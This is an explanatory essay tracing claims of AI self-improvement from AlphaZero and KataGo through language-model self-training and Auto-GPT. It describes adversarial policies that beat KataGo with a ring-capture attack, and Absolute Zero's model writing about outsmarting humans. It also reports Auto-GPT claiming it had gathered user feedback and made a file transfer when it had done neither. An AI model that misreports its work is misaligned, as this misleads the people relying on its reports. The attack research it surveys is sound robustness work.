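In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the new program as evidence for his side. As he remembered it, Hanson had expected progress to depend more on accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies than on a system's basic design. AlphaGo Zero, developed inside one laboratory, had a simpler design and became stronger without using centuries of human Go knowledge. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than all of them.

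Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo Zero "clearly isn't a general AI", and he did not claim that an intelligence explosion was under way. He concluded from the speed of its gains that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM."

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could grow across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of computer science's many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. Software for most real problems combines many such tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. One impressive system built mainly from one simple tool is therefore weak evidence about whether a general AI could be simple. He suggested looking instead at the complexity of the strongest broad systems, such as the human brain.

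Hanson was right on the narrow point, since success in Go can't show how hard it is to be good at everything. But Yudkowsky was right to be surprised by how little specialised machinery was necessary. Language models have partly supported his view, because they also have a fairly simple, general design and handle a very wide range of tasks. However, they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is much closer to relying on the accumulated knowledge Hanson had emphasised than to starting from nothing.

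### What people supplied

The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that the programs had started from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that DeepMind's researchers had built in the rules of each game, the layout of the board, the tree search and the convolutional layers. They had also programmed AlphaGo Zero to treat rotated and reflected boards as equivalent. He noted that most of the seventeen people behind the AlphaGo Zero paper knew Go well, and that one, Fan Hui, was a European champion.

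The phrase "without human knowledge" in the AlphaGo Zero paper's title is accurate for strategy but misleading for the system as a whole. Silver and colleagues list in the paper most of the knowledge they supplied, beginning with the rules. AlphaZero was given no human openings, piece values or example games, and it worked without AlphaGo Zero's special treatment of rotated boards. Its success in three games with the same settings shows that the method was not tailored to Go.

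Marcus also argued that the results might extend only to games of the same kind, with two players, no chance and no hidden information. Later programs overcame two of the specific limits he named. He expected a program to need retraining for a board of a different size, but KataGo, a later Go program, learned to play on many sizes with one network. He also said the programs could not learn the rules of a game. In 2019 Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learns its own model of how a game responds to moves and searches inside that model. It matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go and set a new standard on Atari video games, without using the rules in its search.

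MuZero still depended on a perfect simulator in one way, because it learned its model by playing the real game, which supplied the legal moves and the result. At about 200 moves a game and 800 simulations a move, AlphaZero's Go run took more than three trillion simulated steps. A program can compute each of those steps quickly and exactly. This kind of training also requires a checkable score, which the rules of a game provide with almost no computation.

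The method does work on other problems when people can recast them as games with exact rules and a checkable score. In 2022, researchers found faster ways to multiply matrices using AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero. It played a single-player game scored by the number of multiplications. Silver and Hassabis had also hoped in 2017 for progress on protein folding. DeepMind made that progress with AlphaFold, but the program learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had determined in the laboratory.

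AI research looks much less like Go. An experiment can take days and cost a great deal, and no rule determines which laboratory's idea has won. Researchers who applied self-play to language models faced the same difficulty, which made the 2023 rumour that OpenAI's Q* was an AlphaZero for language harder to believe.

### KataGo: people improve the learning method

The loop could not change its own learning method, so people had to improve that method. The clearest case is KataGo, by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go took the equivalent of one TPU running for about 41 years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the method, took the equivalent of one GPU running for about 74 years. KataGo surpassed ELF's final strength after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a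 fiftieth of ELF's computation.

Wu got there by making several changes and testing what happened without each one. Taking out a single change made training between 1.25 and 1.65 times as long. Two of them show how such gains arise:

- Accurate move targets need long searches, but learning to predict the winner needs many games. Wu ran a full search on only a quarter of the turns and a quick one on the rest, so the program finished more games at little extra cost.
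- In Go, the player with more territory wins. Instead of predicting just the winner, KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point on the board and the final score. When it loses because it misjudged one corner, the error points to that corner.

The measured savings multiply to a factor of about 9. Wu thought this was an underestimate because his tests lasted only two days, and he attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering. KataGo also used some hand-written information about Go, such as which stones can be trapped, so part of its speed came from human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes KataGo as its closest practical precedent and cautions that a technique that saves time in Go may not do so in chess.

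No version of AlphaZero could have found a 50-fold improvement in learning speed by playing more games, because nothing in the game rewarded learning faster.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A program that trains by playing itself can have weaknesses that those games never expose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacking programs against a frozen copy of KataGo, using the same general method but learning only from the attacker's moves. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo when it was playing well above the level of the best humans, and training them took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

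The attackers played Go so poorly that amateurs beat them easily. In the main attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger until the attacker captures it. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of the games. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

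These results change how one should read the rating curves, because a rating from games among versions of the same program measures progress against those versions. The programs really were stronger than human professionals in ordinary play, as the curves indicated. But their training score came from games against opponents with the same blind spot, so it could keep rising while the blind spot remained.

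KataGo's developer and outside researchers then tried to repair the fault. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's training run had begun to start a small share of its games from positions based on the ring attack. The updated program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of the games.
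- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers alternated for nine rounds between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A fresh attacker then beat the final version in 81% of games, with less than 5% of the computing that the defender had used.
- **A different architecture.** They replaced the convolutional network with a transformer and trained it to professional level. It lost to the same kind of attack.

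The third test ruled out the convolutional design as the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play. A program that only plays opponents that share its habits may learn a way of judging groups that works against them but fails badly on rings. The defences helped somewhat when KataGo had more time to search, but human beginners can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation.

### Silver's case for learning from experience

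In the April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote that AI was running out of useful human data. They expected the next large gains to come from agents that learn from the consequences of their own actions, as AlphaZero did. Instead of the result of a game, they proposed that agents learn from real-world measurements, such as a person's heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a tutor, or carbon dioxide levels for climate work.

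Such scores would let the method work beyond board games, but they are slower and less reliable than a game's result. A Go program learns within minutes whether it has won, while a carbon dioxide reading may take years to respond to an agent's actions, and many other factors affect it too.

Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that Silver had left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a planned "superlearner" that would rediscover language, science and mathematics from its own experience, without imitation or pre-training on human data. They present this as an aim and report no results. They also say the agent would learn "in a world built to teach it", so someone would first have to build that world and decide what counts as success in it.

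## Language models trained on their own output, 2022 to 2025

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could learn from their own games because the rules determined who had won. From 2022, researchers tried something similar with language models. They had a model write answers, kept some of them, and trained the model on those. This method, called self-training, is older than language models. Researchers had already used image classifiers to label unlabelled pictures, then trained the classifiers on those labels.

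Descriptions of the idea grew bolder with language models, and many came from the researchers themselves. In *STaR*, published in March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues presented what they believed was the first technique that let a pre-trained language model repeatedly use its own abilities "to improve itself". That October Huang, Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google, titled their paper *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. In December a survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, covered both papers under the heading "Bootstrapping & Self-Improving". It described a cycle in which each improved model writes better training data, "which in turn leads to further improvements".

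Researchers became more ambitious. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues began with the needs of future "superhuman agents" and introduced a model that grades its own answers. In *Absolute Zero* (May 2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues looked forward to "continuous self-improvement entirely without human intervention". In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (June 2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues concluded that language models could "autonomously incorporate new knowledge" by updating their own weights.

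All five methods changed the model's weights, unlike the later agents that edit their scaffolds, and all five raised scores. But a model trained only on its own output gets no new information from outside. How much each method could improve the model depended on how it selected which text to keep.

### Learning from an answer key

Language models solve problems better when they write out their steps before answering. Few collections of problems come with written steps, but many come with correct answers. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, gets the steps from the model. One round goes like this:

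1. A program shows the model about ten problems with worked solutions, then asks it to solve every problem in a training set in the same style.
2. The program compares each final answer with the answer key and keeps the solutions that got it right.
3. For each problem that the model got wrong, the program reveals the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. It keeps the successful attempts but deletes the hint, as if the model had worked the answer out unaided.
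4. The program trains a fresh copy of the original model on everything it has kept. That copy writes the solutions in the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues added the third step because the model learned nothing from failed attempts, so the loop otherwise stopped once the model could solve no new problems.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" (2022) tested self-training on GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion weights. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question and was then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, its accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. Self-written reasoning doesn't explain the whole rise, because the same model reached 60.0% after ordinary training on the questions and their answers. Still, it almost matched GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, which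 scored 73.0% after ordinary training. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems in words, GPT-J went from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% after ordinary training. That took 36 rounds of self-training, plus 10 more in which the model was also given the correct answers as hints for problems it had got wrong.

The program checked only the last line of each solution against the answer key. A random guess among five options is right one time in five, so the program kept some solutions that reached the right option by bad reasoning. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have a certain property and that its chosen option had it, without explaining why. Zelikman and colleagues also tried to collect more correct answers by making the model's sampling more random. This brought in more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and the models trained on them performed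 worse.

A model must also be able to solve some of the problems before the loop can start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, solved too few to learn even addition this way. Someone had to write the questions and work out the answers beforehand.

### Thirty-two answers and a vote

Zelikman and colleagues suggested that a model's most common answer might replace the answer key. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had shown that a model is more accurate if it answers a question many times, with some randomness, and takes the most common answer. That answer was also more likely to be right when more of the attempts agreed on it.

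Huang, Gu and colleagues turned the vote into a training method for PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion weights. In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four main courses at $20 each, then leaves a 20% tip. The total is (10 + 4 × 20) × 1.2 = $108. In one attempt, the model left out the appetiser and got 80 × 1.2 = $96.

PaLM answered every training question 32 times. If 19 attempts at the restaurant problem reach $108, 8 reach $96 and 5 reach other totals, the program, which has no answer key, accepts $108 because it is the most common. It discards the other 13 attempts and writes each of the 19 in four formats, some with the reasoning and some with only the answer, which makes 76 training examples. After training on these and on the most common answers to thousands of other questions, the model is more likely to count the appetiser on its first attempt.

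Before training, PaLM solved 56.5% of GSM8K's test problems with a single attempt and 74.4% by a vote among its attempts. After training, it solved 73.5% with a single attempt, so training had given a single attempt nearly all the benefit of voting. A vote among the trained model's attempts reached 82.1%. The paper's abstract gives the result as 74.4% to 82.1%, which compares voting before and after training. Huang, Gu and colleagues reported one round of this training.

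Like search in AlphaZero, the vote produces better answers than the network's first guess. But the vote can be wrong, whereas AlphaZero also learned from the real result of each game.

Voting works when the right answer is the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that if a model is right only 30% of the time, the right answer can still win the vote as long as the model's mistakes differ from one another. If the other 70% of attempts are spread evenly over 14 wrong answers, then in 32 attempts the right answer gets about 10 votes and each wrong one gets one or two.

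Suppose the wording of a problem leads the model to make the same mistake in 40% of its attempts, while it gets the right answer in 30%. The mistake gets about 13 votes to the right answer's 10, and it wins about seven times in ten. With more attempts it would win more often, and with thousands it would win practically every time. When the mistake wins, the program trains the model on the faulty reasoning and discards the correct attempts, so the model would start a second round more prone to the mistake than it was in the first.

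Majority voting can pick wrong answers, which is a practical problem for weaker models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small language models, voting does harm on most hard science problems. Huang, Gu and colleagues knew that a winning answer was "not necessarily" correct. On GSM8K's training questions, however, wrong winners usually had fewer votes and so contributed fewer examples, and the researchers relied on this pattern. PaLM was strong enough at school arithmetic for this to work. When they tried the method on UL2, a much weaker public model, its voting accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 6.4% to 7.9%.

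PaLM supplied the answers, but people had written the questions. When PaLM also wrote the questions, starting from ten real ones, the accuracy of a single attempt rose to 66.2%, compared with 73.5% when people wrote them. *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes that the method also requires answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

### The model as its own judge

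Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. If a model writes 32 cover letters, no two will be the same, so there are no matching answers to count. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, had the model grade its own answers instead.

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each of thousands of new requests and graded each answer out of 5, three times. They then trained the model to make the answer with the highest average grade more probable and the one with the lowest less probable. They counted three iterations, but the first was the training on human examples, so the model learned from its own grades only twice.

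"Self-Rewarding Language Models" (2024) measured progress with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its model won 9.9% of the comparisons at first, 15.4% after one round of learning from its own grades, and 20.4% after two.

This method comes closer to recursion than voting does, because training improves the same model that does the grading. Yuan and colleagues measured how often the model agreed with human graders on which of two answers was better. Agreement was 65.1% before the model trained on grading examples, which the researchers had selected using human rankings, and 78.7% afterward. Two rounds of self-training then raised it to 80.4% and 81.7%. Self-training therefore improved the grader by 3 points, compared with 13.6 points from the examples selected using human rankings.

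Some of the apparent progress may be due to longer answers, which tend to get better grades. The average answer more than doubled in length over the three iterations. In the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 requests, later versions did beat the starting point by wider margins. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, and on a benchmark of school science questions from 57.5% to 53.1%. The researchers thought the method mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew, and wrote that the effect "likely saturates". *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also described existing self-rewarding methods as performing poorly in mathematics.

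Mathematics is also where a model's opinion of its own work is easiest to check. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to solve a problem, review the solution and answer again. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 was right 95.5% of the time at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When the program checked the answer key and stopped the reviews once the answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. They traced the gains from self-correction reported in two earlier papers to this use of the key. On the same benchmark, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

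The wording of the request also mattered. With a milder prompt, GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a point. These tests did not change the models' weights, and they used models from 2023. Newer models trained on many checkable problems often catch their own mistakes partway through a solution. Still, the results show why grades from a model of that generation were risky to train on.

A simplified calculation shows what happens when a model's opinion is the only guide. In a version of self-rewarding that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the grade for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. The training then aims to shift the model's preference between two answers by the difference between their grades. If it hits that target exactly, the new odds between any two answers *y* and *y′* are the square of the old odds:

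π₍ₜ₊₁₎(*y*) / π₍ₜ₊₁₎(*y′*) = [πₜ(*y*) / πₜ(*y′*)]²

Here πₜ(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* after *t* rounds. Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% for three possible answers. The first answer's probability rises to 47% after one round, 61% after two, 83% after three and 98% after four. The model becomes nearly certain of an answer that it only slightly preferred at the start. Accuracy rises quickly if the answers it initially prefers are usually right, but no number of further rounds will correct a wrong one.

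### Learning from new texts

Zweiger and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same objection to methods based on voting or self-grading, calling them "fundamentally limited" by the model's current ability to evaluate. They wanted the model to learn from outside material. Their method, SEAL, trains a model to write study notes for itself.

Training a language model on a short text teaches it surprisingly little about that text. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on questions about passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension benchmark, without letting it see the passages. It answered 32.7% correctly before any training on a passage and 33.5% afterwards. SEAL works as follows:

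1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes, each listing statements that follow from it.
2. A program trains a temporary copy of the model on each set.
3. Each copy answers human-written questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program trains the main model to write notes like the set whose copy scored best.

After two rounds of 50 passages each, accuracy was 47.0%. The model's ordinary notes, without steps 2 to 4, had already raised it to 39.7%, so learning to write better notes added 7.3 points. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. When the researchers trained the model on 200 passages together, SEAL scored 43.8% and the ordinary notes 41.0%, a gap of 2.8 points.

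SEAL can more reasonably be called recursive than most self-training, because it improves the model's ability to teach itself. But the training could not run on a passage without questions written by people. Zweiger and colleagues suggested that the model might write its own questions, which would make the training rely on the model's own judgement again.

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Over five attempts at each of eight puzzles, it succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), up from 8 (20%) before the reinforcement learning. The model picked settings and ways to vary the examples from a menu that people had prepared, much as NASNet's controller picked from 13 operations. A configuration that people had chosen by hand solved all eight puzzles, because the researchers had selected puzzles that it could solve.

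SEAL also included nothing to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older knowledge when new training adjusts the weights that hold it. When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell.

### Problems the model sets itself

Absolute Zero, mainly the work of researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, removed the human-written problems as well. The model writes a short program and an input for it, both in the programming language Python. The computer runs the program and records the output. Hiding one part of the result gives a puzzle with a known solution:

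- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The same model then tries to solve the puzzles, and Python checks its answers. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The setter earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle that the solver gets right one time in ten earns 0.9. The researchers supplied one starting program, which returned its input.

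Zhao and colleagues trained a coding version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. Its average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on code.

The gain would look smaller from a fairer starting point. The 40.2% came from a raw model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, also publishes an instruction-trained version of the general 7-billion-weight model, and that version averaged 46.7%. On Llama 3.1, another company's model, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points, while training on human-written mathematics problems added 4.5.

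"Zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned to write Python programs from an enormous amount of human-written text and code.

The researchers also measured how much the model gained from learning to set better problems, the part of the system closest to an AI improving its own ability to improve. They ran the method on the general version of Qwen without training the problem setter, so the model still wrote problems but earned no reward for good ones. It averaged 45.4%, against 46.8% for the full method and 39.8% for the raw model. Most of the 7-point gain therefore came from practice at solving problems, and only 1.4 points came from learning to set them.

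While reasoning, the Llama version also wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment" and asked for more work on safety. The passage is weak evidence of any plan, since it came from a small model that averaged only 19% on the benchmarks. But it illustrates a drawback of letting a model write its own curriculum, because Python checks only whether the answers are right, not what else the model learns to write.

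### How long the gains lasted

| Method | Model | What decided which text to keep | Rounds | Score before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STaR | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | human answer key | 36, plus 10 with hints | 3.1% to 10.7% (GSM8K) |
| Majority vote | PaLM, 540 billion | the model's most common answer | 1 | 74.4% to 82.1% (GSM8K, by vote) |
| Self-rewarding | Llama 2, 70 billion | the model's own grades | 2 | 9.9% to 20.4% (AlpacaEval) |
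| SEAL | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | human-written questions | 2 | 33.5% to 47.0% (SQuAD, no passage) |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | Python | continuous | 40.2% to 50.4% (code and mathematics) |

These scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Most of the papers also report too few rounds to show whether gains continued. The self-rewarding model gained 5.4 points and then 5.1 before the experiment ended. Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until its scores stopped rising. In SEAL, returns diminished after the second round.

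Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, ran longer loops. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on their own answers to four benchmarks, using three versions of the method. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or dipped slightly. In one of the largest gains, Llama 2 went from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K. The conditions were favourable, because the program used the correct answers to sort good solutions from bad in every round.

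Wu and colleagues then asked what the training had improved. They gave the first version of one model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had failed and a later version had solved. The first version solved nearly all of them. On multiple-choice questions, this is weak evidence, since 64 random guesses among five options will almost certainly include the right one. But the pattern also held in mathematics and programming, where guessing seldom works. Self-training had mostly taught the model to give, on its first try, answers that it could already give occasionally.

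This is useful because an ability that appears once in 64 attempts has little practical value. It also helps explain why the gains stopped. Self-training can make a rare success common, but it needs at least some successes to train on.

Other abilities got worse as the scores rose. The models' answers became less varied with every round. Huang, Gu and colleagues had seen a sign of this in PaLM, which after self-training needed more random sampling to get the best results from a vote among its answers. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems at five difficulty levels. With two of the three methods, its algebra scores fell over the rounds. With the third they rose, but mainly on easy problems, and the gap between easy and hard ones widened. Wu and colleagues called the pattern "self-improvement reversal".

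### Model collapse

All of these loops filter what the model writes. Without filtering, the text gets worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this effect model collapse and demonstrated it in *Nature* in July 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

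*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the decline mainly to a steady loss of information about the real data. Rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one text out of 1,000, and each new model trains on 1,000 texts by the previous one. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training texts, there is a 37% chance that the next set of texts will not include the fact. No later model can then recover it. After five generations, the chance that the fact is gone is about 73%.

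In the same example, the fact would survive if the original 1,000 texts stayed in the training data, which is the main reply to fears of collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if developers add each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing it. The internet is more like this, since old human writing does not vanish when models publish new text.

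The dispute continued. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), one group found that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and that fresh real data may be necessary in every round in the long run. But the basic experiments used unfiltered text. Checking each answer against a key or running it in Python adds information in every round, so model collapse does not show that self-training with a good check must fail.

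### What became standard

Training on machine-written text is now common practice. Much of that text is written by large models to train smaller ones, and Huang, Gu and colleagues had already shown how well this works. They trained a version of PaLM with 8 billion weights on the large model's winning solutions, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.0% to 33.4%. A version with 62 billion weights reached 57.4%, slightly better than a single attempt by the original 540-billion-weight model. The smaller models gained so much because they were learning from a stronger model, which is not possible when a model trains on its own output.

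Self-written reasoning became even more important. Zhao and colleagues trace it from STaR to OpenAI's o1 in 2024, one of the first models to use it at large scale, and to R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that matched o1. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes its own reasoning, and the training program rewards reasoning that reaches the right answer. Some later methods still used majority voting in place of an answer key.

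This training runs in many small steps instead of a few large rounds, so counting the rounds that improve the model is no longer very useful. How long the gains last depends on the model and on the supply of problems. In the Absolute Zero experiments, the model with 3 billion weights levelled off after about 200 steps, while those with 7 and 14 billion were still improving. Zhang and colleagues described quick levelling-off in their 2026 review. To avoid it, developers need a reliable way to check answers and new problems that are hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough for it to solve sometimes.

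## Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, 2023

In spring 2023 a program called Auto-GPT became famous for supposedly improving itself, although, unlike self-training, it never changed the weights of its model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Auto-GPT was a scaffold that gave GPT-4 a goal, carried out the command the model wrote in reply, and sent back the result so the model could choose the next command. A smaller program, BabyAGI, ran GPT-4 through a to-do list in much the same way. As Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* pointed out that April, neither project trained a model or contained any real advance in machine learning.

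Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer in Edinburgh, began Auto-GPT on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* reproduces his first posts. He called the program EntrepreneurGPT and wanted to see whether GPT-4 could survive in business by making its own decisions, while he did only simple chores for it ("I will simply be its body"). He was partly inspired by the safety testing before GPT-4's release, in which an outside group had checked whether the model could gather resources and copy itself to other computers.

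BabyAGI began with a similar idea. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture capitalist, had seen people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. A friend came up with the name, a joke about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Nakajima was mainly an investor, and he was surprised when other developers started running his code.

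On 1 April Richards tweeted that Auto-GPT could now write its own code with GPT-4 and run it, which allowed it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". The next day Andrej Karpathy, a researcher at OpenAI, called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for language models. By 3 April Auto-GPT was the top trending project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. On 21 April it passed 100,000 stars, GitHub's version of a "like". According to the venture capital firm Sequoia, that was more than Kubernetes or Node.js, which many companies depend on. BabyAGI had 12,000 stars.

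### One turn of the loop

Auto-GPT's loop ran as follows:

1. The user names the agent, describes its role and lists up to five goals. The goals shown in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) are to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses.
2. The program adds standing rules and a menu of commands. One rule warns the model that its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files at once. Another tells it to expect no help from the user. The commands include searching Google, putting a question to a web page and starting another GPT agent with a task of its own. Others write files and run Python code.
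3. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format, with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work and one command from the menu.
4. The program shows the reply to the user, who approves or rejects the command. The user can also approve the next hundred steps in advance, or turn on a continuous mode that never asks.
5. Ordinary code carries out the command and returns the result as text.
6. The program adds the reply and the result to its record, builds a new prompt and calls GPT-4 again.

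GPT-4 kept no information between calls, so every prompt had to contain all the context the model needed. The standard version could handle about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. That is roughly 6,000 words, or a few web pages.

Both programs therefore kept a second store of notes. A separate, smaller model turned each note into a list of numbers (1,536 of them in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*), and notes on similar subjects got similar lists. Before each call, the program turned the current topic into a list too, found the stored notes with the closest lists, and pasted them into the prompt. An agent comparing the prices of shoes would get back its earlier notes on shoe prices. But because the program picked notes by subject, it might miss the one recording that a job was already done.

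BabyAGI initially had fewer than 150 lines of code, compared with Auto-GPT's 7,300. Instead of a menu of commands, it had a list of tasks and three prompts. The first told GPT-4 to carry out the task at the top of the list and included related earlier results. The second gave it the new result and asked for more tasks, and the third told it to put the list in order. The program then repeated the cycle. Kahn notes that Nakajima's original version did not act on any of the answers. If the task was to set up a food bank, GPT-4 wrote a passage about setting one up, and the program stored the text.

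The loop could change files, notes and the list of tasks, but not GPT-4 itself. The model ran on OpenAI's computers, and the programs could only send it text and receive text back, so it was still the same model after 1,000 turns. The notes seldom built up for long. Sequoia observed that people started an agent for one job and did not use it again, so the agent learned nothing from earlier attempts.

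### The self-improvement video

Richards attached a video to his tweet, and Digital Trends' *Auto-GPT* describes it under the heading "Improve its own code". In the video, Auto-GPT reads a short sample file of mathematical functions, adds tests, runs them and gets an error. It finds that "radius" is misspelt, corrects it and reruns the tests, which pass. Digital Trends estimated that a person could have found the mistake in seconds, while the program took about a minute.

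Writing tests and reacting to their results was a useful ability that later coding agents depend on. But the video showed Auto-GPT debugging a sample file that somebody else wrote and that was not part of Auto-GPT. The phrase "its own code" made this unclear because it can mean either code that Auto-GPT wrote or the code that Auto-GPT consists of.

Auto-GPT could in principle have been used to revise its own scaffold, the code that called GPT-4. It was written in ordinary Python, and one of its commands sent GPT-4 a piece of code with suggestions and returned a revised version. A user could have given it a copy of its own source to revise. Some later programs were built to make this kind of change to themselves. The same GPT-4 would still have made every decision, however, and Richards published no evidence that a revised Auto-GPT was any better at revising code.

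The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT* cautiously put "supposedly" in front of the self-improvement claim. The Latch, an Australian site, linked the tweet to the "AI singularity", the point at which machines that improve themselves escape human control. In Windows Central's *AutoGPT is the first ChatGPT-based AI tool*, a reporter asked the program to explain what it was. It searched the web and returned a summary in which it could "recursively debug, develop, and self-improve", nearly word for word what Richards had tweeted. The reporter called its ability to improve itself "without any outside interference" mind-blowing, though the evidence was only a claim the program had found online and repeated.

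### What users found

Tom's Hardware tried both programs for a couple of weeks in April and could not find a practical job that either did well. Its reviewer asked Auto-GPT for a three-page website for an invented design company, including a privacy policy stating that the company collects no user data. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, Auto-GPT had produced the three pages, but the home page described a team of experienced developers who did not exist, and the privacy policy listed the personal data that the company would collect.

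In another session, Auto-GPT wrote a Windows tutorial and announced that it would test the text on a group of users, though it had no users to ask. The reviewer approved the step out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the program reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", but the text had barely changed. It also reported a successful file transfer to a web server it could not reach. When asked for five tutorials, BabyAGI wrote the first, replaced its whole task list and began again at number one. It continued until the reviewer stopped it.

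In all of these failures GPT-4 was judging its own work, and nothing outside the model checked whether its claims were true. The video had looked better partly because a Python program crashes on an error such as a misspelt name, while nothing similar happens when a privacy policy contains a false sentence.

### The arithmetic of fifty steps

A long chain of steps fails much more often than any single step. If a job takes 50 steps, each with a 95% chance of going right, and one uncorrected error spoils the job, the chance of success is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

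| Chance that each step succeeds | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost zero |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model that is right 95% of the time seems excellent in conversation, where a person reads each answer and corrects the odd mistake, but it is nearly useless on its own for 50 steps. The table also shows that increasing its reliability from 95% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 8% to 61%.

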